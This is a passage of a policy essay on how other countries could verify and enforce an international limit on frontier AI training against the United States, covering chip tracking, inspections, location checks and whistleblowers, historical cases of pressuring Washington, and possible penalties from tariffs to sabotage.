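A register would follow each AI chip from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that key companies in the supply chain register their production sites with a central verifier. Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who think further work could trace much of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for. Finding out where the chips are is harder than finding out who owns them, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips.

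Counting chips is one of the few checks on the United States that its partners could start without American permission. Taiwan and South Korea could compare the production records of their processor and memory makers to estimate how many chips American designers have received. The United States set a precedent for such requests in 2021, when the Commerce Department asked chipmakers, including TSMC and Samsung, for supply data. TSMC answered without naming its customers. An inspectorate would next need to know who bought the chips, and Nvidia has those customers' names.

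Satellites also need no permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. This conclusion rests on a single open study, in which software that searched satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that nobody can rule out that a determined government has hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

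For the United States, forbidden runs in known data centres may be a bigger worry than hidden sites. American data centres generally leave a trail of building permits, company filings and local news reports, which makes them hard to hide. But the country has many large ones where a forbidden run could take place, and a satellite image of a Texas data centre with 200,000 chips does not show what the chips are computing.

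### Checking what a cluster is doing

The simplest way to detect a breach is to send inspectors into the data centres. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would accept continuous on-site checks at every declared cluster. If the checks could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install their own cameras facing the chips to check that nobody adds, removes or alters any.

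AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs. They could then enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI systems run AI research by themselves. The proposal needs no new technology, since the companies already keep most of these records.

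The weak point of inspection is that it would expose companies' secrets. AI Frontiers answers that states can already steal these fairly easily, so inspection would reveal little more. That may be true of some secrets, but orderly access to a whole company is worth more than what a spy can steal. The exchange would also be uneven, because the United States is ahead of China and would probably reveal more than it learned, and most of its other partners have no frontier lab to open in return. Embedding evaluators in a company by agreement with its managers doesn't settle the matter either. Wagman points out that this solves the problem inside the lab but not between rival states.

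Checks that reveal less are harder to build. Workload classification uses external measurements, such as power draw and network traffic, to judge whether a cluster is training a model. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to mislead them.

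Even software that classifies jobs with 95% accuracy would raise far more false alarms than correct ones if forbidden training runs are rare. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 large jobs, of which ten are forbidden runs, and the software is wrong about 5% of jobs of either kind. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden runs and raise about 500 false alarms. Inspectors could therefore use classification to decide where to look, but they would need stronger evidence to accuse Washington of a breach.

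The stronger evidence might come from replaying a training run. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier later picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the computation and checks that the results match. If 5% of the record is false, a verifier who repeats 60 randomly chosen intervals has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false part. This method can establish whether the developer carried out a run as declared, but inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time to rule out undeclared runs.

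Work on detection has reached the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own trial, which monitors network traffic and repeats computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies have an interest in the success of the tools they build. A rack holds a few dozen chips at most, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands or more.

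Hardware could in principle do the checking. Engineers have proposed circuits that count a chip's operations, and others that stop the chip unless it regularly receives a valid digital licence. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began now, enough would be in use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. That would be too late for a government that expects the race to be over in three years. The chips already installed would also lack the new circuits.

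### Location checks and American law

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 km away, and using several servers narrows down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

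In early December 2026 Congress was close to making some form of tracking compulsory. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that party leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The act would require the Commerce Department to make rules for tracking advanced chips sent abroad, by checking their location or monitoring inventories. Even then, the timing method may not be compulsory, because a U.S. House of Representatives draft of the act (2025) would also have accepted periodic on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept control of their chips.

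The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but on 30 November it announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

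Both the bill and Nvidia's requirement concern chips outside the United States, so they would give Washington more information about its partners' data centres without giving the partners any about American ones. A coalition could ask for the same checks on chips in the United States, using servers run by other members. These checks would cost little, and a refusal would be informative. However, they could only confirm that a chip is in Virginia, not what it is being used to train.

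### Whistleblowers

Employees may notice a breach that no instrument can detect. Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer spread its work over fairly small clusters, which satellites fail to detect. A large training run needs many skilled people, and at an American company some of them would probably object to breaking a treaty.

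Employees who reported a breach to an international inspectorate would be taking a considerable risk. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities, but not those who go to the inspectorate. If the White House had approved and classified the run, an employee who told foreigners about it could face prosecution. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A treaty should therefore require each member to legalise reports to the inspectorate before the limit takes effect.

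Several weak detection methods can together deter a breach. In the earlier worked example, the coalition needed a 40% chance of detection to deter a breach, or 80% if the breach would halve the partners' leverage. If chip counts, inspections and whistleblowers each had a 30% chance of exposing a breach, and those chances were independent, the combined chance would be about 66%, which meets the 40% threshold but not the 80% one. The real figure would probably be lower, because the chances are unlikely to be independent. A president who can turn inspectors away can probably frighten employees as well.

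### When the accused designs the chips

Most verification proposals are designed for a verifier at least as capable as the country it checks. When the United States is the suspect, the verifiers are less capable than the country they check. American companies design the chips, write the software that runs on them and install the secret keys that chips use to sign their reports. A signed statement that a chip has stayed within its limit is only as trustworthy as the company that holds the key, and the US government can pressure that company.

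The United States also has the best intelligence services, so the other members may depend on it to find breaches elsewhere but have little chance of spotting an American one. Its past conduct gives them reason for caution. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. From 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. These customers bought from a neutral country partly to avoid being spied on, but many of the machines were rigged so that the company's owners could read the messages.

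Nuclear negotiators worked on a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to let the agency check plutonium from dismantled warheads without learning the warheads' design. Their answer was an instrument with an information barrier. Detectors would measure the radiation from a sealed container, and a computer inside the instrument would compare the readings with agreed thresholds. The inspector would see only a green or red light for each question, such as whether the container held more than a certain mass of plutonium.

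The host worries that such a device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. Building it jointly helps with both fears. The two sides agree on a simple design and make several copies, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use and which to take apart. The three parties produced a model agreement along with the technical work, but Washington and Moscow never put it into effect, so the method has not been tested against a government with a strong reason to cheat.

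An AI version would answer questions such as "did this cluster train anything above the limit?" while the model and its data stayed inside. Ansari describes a proposal in which the developer and the verifier would replay parts of a run on a neutral cluster that both trust. But that cluster would need chips, quite possibly American ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid part of this difficulty by recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor both sides must trust. This would provide raw evidence of what declared machines did, but detecting undeclared machines would require other methods.

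AI is harder to verify than plutonium, because a warhead instrument examines one object for a short time, while an instrument in a data centre would have to deal with vast amounts of data moving over months. Joint work would therefore have to start well before anyone needed the result. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later their governments brought into force a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests, which had gone unratified largely because of doubts about verification.

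Shared keys would go beyond observation by letting the coalition block training runs. Suppose seven governments each held part of a digital key, and large clusters could start a training run only if at least four approved. The United States could not then authorise a run alone, and no single rival could block one. Ansari rates such schemes as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype. They also work only on chips that check for the key, which American companies would design. Taiwan might be able to help, because TSMC receives the layout of every chip it makes and could refuse designs without the agreed circuit. It is much less certain that its engineers could detect a subtle flaw in that circuit.

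### Middle powers as trusted verifiers

If Washington and Beijing won't accept each other's inspectors, they might accept a third country's. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that technically capable states between the two, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, can gain influence by certifying what the rivals cannot credibly verify about each other. Even developers don't fully understand how their models work, so the paper argues that trust has to depend on audits and certificates, and therefore on whoever provides them.

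Some evidence suggests that a smaller state can do the technical work. From 2007, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, worked with Britain on methods for verifying that warheads are dismantled, and they jointly developed an information barrier. But Britain had invited Norway to take part, and the work was a rehearsal with a friendly host.

The Korean armistice of 1953 is a less encouraging case, because neutral inspectors could work on the strongest party's side only for as long as it let them. The armistice limited new weapons on both sides and set up a commission from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia to inspect the ports where weapons might arrive. The American-led UN Command complained that the commission's communist members were obstructing inspections in the North, and in 1956 it suspended inspections in the South. In 1957 it announced that it would no longer observe the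 limit on new weapons, and American nuclear weapons arrived in 1958.

Tran's candidates would face the same limit and have weaknesses of their own. South Korea depends on American protection and customers, so China would doubt its neutrality. India is less tied to Washington but has little experience of inspecting frontier data centres. All three countries buy American AI chips. A mixed team would be harder to pressure than any one of them, particularly if each great power nominated some inspectors and a permanent international staff paid them.

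The United States would still want to refuse individual inspectors, as countries under nuclear safeguards can. Iran used this right in 2023 to exclude several of the IAEA's most experienced staff. An AI treaty could allow a few refusals a year and count any more as obstruction. Middle powers could then be credible witnesses, which would help other governments decide whether to believe an accusation, but they could not get into a data centre if Washington denied them access.

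### Why compute limits lose force

Physics largely fixes the significant quantity of plutonium, so it changes little over the decades, but the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as developers find more efficient methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 about 27 months from now, for a training run of the same length. Satellites that could reliably find the larger data centre might miss the smaller one. Better chips shorten the time further, because the same computing then takes less space and power.

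Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish three tasks: tracking new chips, watching declared sites and finding hidden sites. As the limit falls, finding hidden sites fails first. The other two tasks remain feasible at lower limits because inspectors follow each chip individually. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus mostly on declared sites.

Laws that use compute to identify the leading models have the opposite problem. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As developers spend more on training, more models exceed that threshold, and some experts want to raise it to 10²⁶. A limit meant to keep a particular ability out of reach has to be lowered instead, so negotiators who adopted the European threshold and kept raising it would be moving their limit in the wrong direction.

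Lowering the limit on schedule also brings in more companies, and eventually universities, so an agreement that began with a few dozen data centres would have to monitor thousands. Training compute is a less complete measure of what a model can do when developers improve it after the main run or give it more computing time for each answer. Koopmanschap and Barten raise the possibility of banning some research to slow the fall in the compute required, but nobody has measured how much that would help.

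Wagman proposes that governments instead agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow development when they appear. These signs might stay useful for longer than any threshold based on a number of operations, but inspectors would have to look for them inside the companies. As methods improve, the partners would therefore rely less on satellites and Asian factory records, which they can use without asking Washington, and more on access that an American president can withdraw.

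## Imposing costs without splitting the coalition

Once the partners have evidence of a breach, they have to impose a penalty that outweighs what the United States gains from the breach. They also have to keep the penalty in place while Washington gives each of them reasons to drop it. Governments have tried to penalize the United States before, mostly over trade, where much less was at stake than would be in AI.

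### Steel tariffs, 2002–2003

In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of 8% to 30% on ten categories of imported steel. The European Union and seven other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) complained that the tariffs broke trade rules. A WTO panel agreed in July 2003, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the panel's main conclusion on 10 November, according to the US Trade Representative's *Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*.

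The EU had already prepared a penalty. Its trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, had begun planning it more than a year earlier, according to WORLD's *Metal and mettle*, and EU governments had written a list of American goods into law in June 2002. The list covered $2.2 billion of exports, including Florida citrus, Carolina textiles and Midwestern manufactured goods, and the penalty was due to start on 15 December. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December, 15 months early. The EU withdrew its threat minutes later, The Washington Times (2003) reported.

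Bush said the tariffs had achieved their purpose, and his trade representative pointed to higher steel prices and profits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the End, Bush Was Pressed*, the White House had wrongly expected other countries to need about 36 months before they could retaliate, by which time the tariffs would have expired and the 2004 election would be over. It had also underestimated the anger of American companies that buy steel. Analysts thought the tariffs had eliminated as many jobs at those companies as they had saved in steel towns.

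Those companies might eventually have persuaded Bush without the European threat, but it gave him a deadline, and he could satisfy the EU by signing one proclamation. By the time he signed, the tariffs had been in force for almost 21 months, and WTO rules did not entitle foreign steelmakers to compensation for that period. A similar delay in AI would give a developer plenty of time to finish a forbidden training run and deploy the model.

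### Brazil's cotton case

Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies at the WTO in 2002 and won the first ruling in September 2004. Congress ended one of the subsidies in August 2006, and the US government changed its export credit guarantees. Brazil said this was not enough, and the WTO agreed in 2007 and again on appeal in 2008.

Brazil then had trouble finding a penalty that would not hurt Brazilians more than Americans, because tariffs on American goods would have raised costs for its own manufacturers. WTO arbitrators therefore let it suspend protection for some American patents and copyrights once its penalties passed a certain level, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December 2009 Brazil announced penalties of up to $829.3 million for the coming year, $268.3 million of it in areas other than trade in goods.

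Washington paid Brazil to hold off on retaliating. From 2010 it sent $147.3 million a year to a fund for Brazil's cotton industry, while it kept its own main cotton price supports until 2014, when Congress replaced them with a form of insurance. It stopped paying into the fund in October 2013, after about $496 million. A year later Brazil gave up its right to retaliate in return for another $300 million and tighter rules on export credit, according to USTR's *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute* (2014). In 2018 Congress made cotton eligible for price supports again.

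Altogether Washington paid about $796 million, less than the penalties Brazil had announced for a single year. American officials also reduced the penalty in 2010 by shutting Brazilian banks out of the export credit programme. This lowered the harm to Brazil under the WTO's formula, even though total use of the programme had grown since 2008. An AI coalition should be wary of both outcomes. If it let Washington pay for exceeding a training limit, it would in effect be selling permission to exceed it. If it tied the penalty to a formula, American lawyers would look for ways to lower the penalty without complying with the limit.

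### The trade court Washington disabled

The steel and cotton complainants both relied on an appeals court that no longer works. The United States has blocked new appointments to it since 2017, partly because of the cotton rulings, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. The terms of two of the last three judges ended on 10 December 2019, leaving too few to hear an appeal, according to CSIS's *The World Trade Organization*.

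A government that loses a World Trade Organization case can now appeal to a court with no judges, so the ruling never becomes final. The United States did this in February 2026, after China won a case about American clean-energy tax credits (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

On 24 November 2026, a group of 132 members proposed filling the vacancies on the WTO's appeals court for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). American officials say the judges invented obligations that members never accepted. At the same meeting, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs. Brazil can get a panel by asking again, but if it wins, the United States can appeal to a court that has no judges to hear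 the case. Some members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them.

An AI treaty could avoid this problem by keeping judges in office until members appoint their successors. The partners would also need a penalty they could impose without a final ruling from any court that Washington helps staff.

### Iran and INSTEX

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions that also threatened foreign companies trading with Iran. The EU forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions, but most large ones valued the American market far more than the Iranian one and left Iran. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, estimates that they gave up business worth at least €38 billion. The EU law also had weaknesses, including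 waivers that Tehran Bureau blames for taking away much of its force.

Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in January 2019 to let trade with Iran continue without dollars. A European company that had bought Iranian goods would pay a European company that had sold goods to Iran. Iranian companies would do the same among themselves, so no money had to cross the border. But when Washington forced Europe to stop buying Iranian oil, Iran sold Europe much less than it bought, and European importers owed too little to cover what European exporters were due.

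INSTEX completed one transaction, in March 2020, for about €500,000 of medicine. When its ten owner governments dissolved it in March 2023, they blamed Iran for blocking further deals (German Federal Foreign Office, *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX*, 2023). Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, whose author had helped to propose such a company, puts most of the blame on European governments for investing too little in it. Both explanations are plausible, but even a successful INSTEX would have compensated Iran for the American withdrawal while imposing almost no penalty on the United States.

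Europe had been bolder in 1996, when the United States tried to penalise foreign companies that traded with Cuba. The EU threatened to retaliate and Washington backed down, according to Ynet's *In 1990s redux, EU to consider blocking US sanctions over Iran*. Successive presidents then suspended the part of the law that let Americans sue those companies, until Trump allowed the lawsuits in 2019.

### The Greenland dispute, January 2026

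Trump wanted the United States to take over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. In mid-January 2026 he announced a 10% tariff on Denmark and seven other European countries that had opposed him and sent troops to the island. The tariff was to start on 1 February and rise to 25% in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Greenland Threats Reopen Tariff Wounds in Europe* (2026).

The EU had a suspended list of tariffs on €93 billion ($109 billion) of American goods from an earlier dispute. It also considered using its anti-coercion instrument, a law allowing a much wider range of penalties (Parrock, 2026, *EU to stay 'cordial' with US after Trump's Greenland threats*). On 21 January Trump dropped the tariff threat and announced the framework of a deal on Greenland with Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general. He had also stopped threatening to use force, but he was still interested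 in the island.

The White House said the framework was the only reason for dropping the tariffs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Trump said it gave the United States everything it wanted (DW, 2026). An EU diplomat told Parrock that Trump had probably invented the deal to make his retreat look better. The Associated Press credited investors, because American markets had just had their biggest losses since October. Some Republicans were also unhappy. Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska complained that Trump was wasting a chance to talk about economic growth, according to Semafor's *Trump’s play for Greenland blunts economic agenda at home*.

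Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, accepted that other pressures may have mattered but said they would not have worked without European firmness and unity. She had an interest in saying so, but Brookings also concluded that coordinated opposition and falling markets had together constrained Trump. This seems the most likely explanation, because investors would have had less to fear if Europe had given in. However, the EU never had to decide whether to retaliate. France favoured using the anti-coercion instrument and Germany was hesitant, so nobody knows whether their unity would have survived a month of American tariffs.

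### Suez, 1956

The United States has disciplined its allies much more effectively than they have disciplined it. Britain and France attacked Egypt at the end of October 1956, after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. President Eisenhower wanted them to withdraw. Britain was quickly running down its dollar reserves to hold the pound at $2.80. Washington refused to support a British loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and held back emergency oil supplies while the canal was closed.

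Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and announced in early December that it would withdraw. The IMF, with American support, approved about $1.3 billion in credit for Britain only after that announcement. The last British and French troops left on 22 December. France was less exposed, because it had arranged IMF credit before the invasion, but it could not carry on without Britain.

Eisenhower could act without asking ten other governments. Withholding a loan did Americans very little harm, while the damage to Britain grew every week, and Britain had no other lender of that size. Britain could hardly retaliate against the country that protected it from the Soviet Union. A coalition trying to punish the United States would have none of these advantages in full. Selling American government bonds may be the closest equivalent, but private investors hold many of the bonds owned in Europe,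 and a rapid sale would reduce the value of those that Europeans still held.

### When pressure on Washington has worked

| Case | Demand | Penalty | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | End one set of tariffs | Tariffs on $2.2 billion of goods, ready to start | 21 months | Washington lifted the tariffs |
| Cotton | End certain subsidies | Up to $829.3 million a year, authorised but never imposed | 10 years after the first ruling | Washington paid, and changed the subsidies slowly |
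| Trade court | Appoint judges | None | 7 years since the court stopped working | The court is still empty |
| Iran | Keep trade with Iran open | None | Nearly 5 years, until INSTEX closed | American sanctions stayed |
| Greenland | Drop the tariffs and respect Danish sovereignty | Tariffs on €93 billion of goods, prepared but not imposed | Days | Washington dropped the tariffs but still sought a deal on Greenland |
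| Suez, with the United States as enforcer | Leave Egypt | No loan and no emergency oil | About 8 weeks | Britain and France left |

Washington gave way fastest when other governments asked for something narrow, had a penalty ready, stayed united and got help from Americans with their own reasons to object. These conditions did not matter equally. The 132 governments asking for new judges are united behind a narrow demand but have attached no penalty to it. Brazil had no partners imposing penalties, but its own threat was credible enough that Washington paid it. American exporters worried about losing Brazilian customers, while few American companies had business in Iran to lose.

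Six cases are too few to rank the conditions with much confidence. A more serious limitation is that the five cases aimed at Washington all involved breaches with small gains, which a small penalty could outweigh in the compliance test. Bush, for example, could give up steel tariffs without believing he had endangered the country.

Even the tariffs on the EU's Greenland list seem small beside what the United States might gain by breaking the rules on AI. The €93 billion is the value of the goods on the list, not the damage to the United States. A 25% tariff on all of them would raise at most about $27 billion a year, and European buyers would pay some of that. By comparison, American private investors put $109 billion into AI in 2024. Tariffs might deter a president who expected a forbidden model to bring a modest commercial advantage, but probably not one who expected it to decide the balance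 of power.

### How coalitions split

The United States can often break up a coalition more easily than it can satisfy one. Bush exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan from the steel tariffs, according to a WTO summary of the case, and none of the four brought a complaint. The United States also asked the panel for eight separate reports so that it could settle with the complainants individually. The complainants objected strongly. The panel issued a single document that legally counted as eight reports, which preserved the United States' right to make separate deals without delaying the ruling.

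After Trump raised tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, countries typically made separate deals with the United States. Britain reached an agreement in May, and Japan, the EU and South Korea reached theirs in July. They did not retaliate together, although doing so would have given each of them more bargaining power. China retaliated with tariffs and controls on rare-earth exports, and in May it and the United States both cut most of their new tariffs. China produces roughly 70% of the world's rare earths, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, so it could do serious damage without partners.

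Fear of losing American protection is harder to counter than a trade offer. During the Greenland dispute, Canada's Mark Carney warned in Davos that great powers were using trade and supply chains as weapons. Trump replied that Canada got "a lot of freebies" from the United States and should be grateful, Michigan Public (2026) reported. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that one does not simply give up on the transatlantic alliance. Penalizing the United States for breaking an AI limit would put the same alliance at risk over a rule that many voters had never heard of.

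Political scientist Lisa Martin studied about a hundred cases of economic sanctions in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992). She found that governments were more likely to join sanctions when the government leading the effort accepted substantial costs itself and when an international institution supported it. Accepting costs shows the others that the leader is unlikely to back out. An institution helps because its members also deal with each other on other issues, which they can link to the sanctions.

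The Falklands War of 1982 shows both the value and the limits of an institution. The European Community banned imports from Argentina two weeks after Argentina invaded the islands, a British territory, though most members had little at stake there. When the ban came up for renewal in May, Italy and Ireland stopped taking part. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, found in 2000 that sanctions coalitions often fail this way, because members resume trade they had agreed to stop, and that an international organisation's support makes this less likely.

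Martin's findings are only partly reassuring for an AI coalition, because the United States led the sanctions in most such cases. The EU is the most plausible replacement. It has a large market, and because the European Commission runs trade policy for all 27 members, Washington cannot strike a separate tariff deal with Germany. But Taiwan and South Korea would bear most of the cost of a chip cut-off. They would have more reason to trust the EU if it first imposed a penalty that was expensive for Europeans.

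Members could also share the losses. In the earlier example of a joint penalty, success was worth 10 to each of eleven partners and each lost 3 by taking part. Suppose one partner makes the chips and loses 13, while the other ten lose 2 each. The total loss is still 33, but the chipmaker is now worse off by 3 even if the penalty works, so it would accept almost any American offer. If each of the others pays it 1, all eleven are better off by 7. Each would still prefer to let the others act, so they would need to put the money into a common fund before a breach. The fund could pay only members that promise not to settle separately.

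Commentators disagreed in 2026 about whether middle powers could hold together. After the Fable shutdown, Anton Leicht argued that building a frontier AI company outside the United States would take a $500 billion joint project whose members could resist American pressure without defecting, and he did not expect this to happen. guywj replied that pooling chokepoints carries the same risk of defection but costs much less, so the allies should try it first and treat even a collapse as a useful test. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

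The separate trade deals of 2025 support the pessimists, and Greenland is only a brief counterexample. A failed test might also do more harm than guywj suggests, because Washington would learn which ally gave in first and what it wanted in return.

### Penalties for a breach in AI

| Penalty | Could the partners use it against the United States? | When it would start to hurt | Risk of escalation |
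|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply cut | Yes, if Taiwan or South Korea took part | About 2–4 months | High |
| Market exclusion | Yes, especially the EU | Days to months | Moderate |
| Tariffs | Yes | Days, if already in law | Moderate |
| Anti-coercion instrument | Only if Washington put economic pressure on the EU | Probably 6 months or more | Moderate to high |
| Sabotage | Realistically only China or Russia | Possibly at once | Very high |

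**Supply cuts** limit the compute that makes a breach possible, but a complete cut-off would provoke the harshest retaliation, so the partners could slow deliveries instead. Halving Taiwanese production would leave the United States with 19% less compute after a year than it would otherwise have had, compared with 38% less in the earlier example of a complete halt. This weaker penalty would keep some money coming in for the manufacturers, and the partners could tighten it if Washington did not respond.

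Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose using the threat of throttling to reach an agreement on pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast frontier AI advances. They argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to make that threat to encourage a mutual deal. The United States' partners could try the same approach on Washington, promising full chip deliveries as long as it kept to the limit. But Washington could throttle them in return, since they depend on American processors and cloud services. They would also struggle to offer the United States anything as valuable as an end to American restrictions would be to China.

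**Market exclusion** would target the company that carried out the forbidden run. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk, and to fine a developer that refuses. Banning all American models would hurt European users badly, and the temptation to lift the ban would grow as the models improved. Excluding only the model produced by the forbidden run would be easier, since the partners' companies would not yet depend on it. This would reduce the developer's earnings from the breach, but not the model's military value. Washington would probably respond with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over other European rules for technology companies.

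**Tariffs** are the penalty with the best record against Washington. They could start within days if each partner had already passed the list into law, as the EU had in 2002. They would fall mainly on farmers and manufacturers, because American companies sell AI mostly as a service, which tariffs do not cover. That could help create political pressure, but it would give the developer little reason to stop. China Focus also notes that supply chains rerouted around American tariffs on China, so the effect of these tariffs may weaken over time.

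**The anti-coercion instrument** has applied since December 2023. It lets the EU restrict trade in goods and services, investment, public contracts, intellectual property rights and access to financial markets. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. EU governments then decide by qualified majority (55% of members representing 65% of the population) whether there has been coercion. The EU must try to negotiate before it retaliates. No single government can veto the finding, so Washington would have to persuade several governments to block it.

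However, the law covers only economic coercion, in which a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or one of its members. Exceeding a training limit would not count, but a US threat of tariffs to make the EU drop a penalty for the breach probably would. The law is therefore better suited to protecting the coalition's other penalties than to punishing the breach, and its slow timetable matters less if the EU prepares its response in advance. Using it could turn a limited dispute into a much wider one, because it allows measures against services and patents, from which American companies earn a great deal in Europe.

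**Sabotage** would be far more dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable its projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They think rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and could go on to bomb data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the great powers' position. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments clarify the steps of escalation and build data centres away from cities.

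Unlike a supply cut, sabotage could stop a training run on chips the United States already owns. But critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Three researchers at RAND, an American think tank, questioned whether governments could observe a rival's progress well enough and warned that threats of attack could make a crisis less stable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI development has no obvious point at which sabotage becomes justified, and that sabotage might fail. Supporters could answer that nuclear powers have also lived with vague red lines, but those powers knew that retaliation would be devastating. A cyberattack that delayed a training run by a few weeks might only lead the United States to hide the next one better.

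The middle powers in an oversight coalition could not win such a confrontation and do not want to start one. China might be able to win one and willing to start it, but its actions could split the coalition immediately. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its promise of mutual defence. If China sabotaged an American data centre to enforce the training limit, the United States could ask Britain, France and Germany to help defend it, even though they were trying to punish it too.

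## Using the strongest member's own courts, legislature and voters

A president who can ignore a Dutch tariff still has to deal with American judges, Congress and voters. If Congress writes a training limit into law, a company that exceeds it breaks American law, an agency has a rule to enforce, and a rival developer may be able to ask a judge to stop the training run. Voters can also judge the president against a public promise. In the compliance test, these domestic consequences count against a breach even if no foreign government acts.

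### Evidence that treaties work from inside

The best-known evidence comes from human rights treaties, which other governments rarely enforce. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons found statistically that ratifying these treaties improved countries' practices on average, on measures such as fair trials, torture and child labour. Some earlier statistical studies had found no benefit. Simmons also traced how campaigners used the treaties in Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia.

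Simmons expected the effect mainly in countries in political transition, because people in stable autocracies have little chance of winning their treaty rights and people in stable democracies already have most of them. The United States is a stable democracy, but its citizens have no protection against a dangerous training run, so they would have something to demand. Their motive may be weaker than a torture victim's, though, because the danger is uncertain and spread over everyone.

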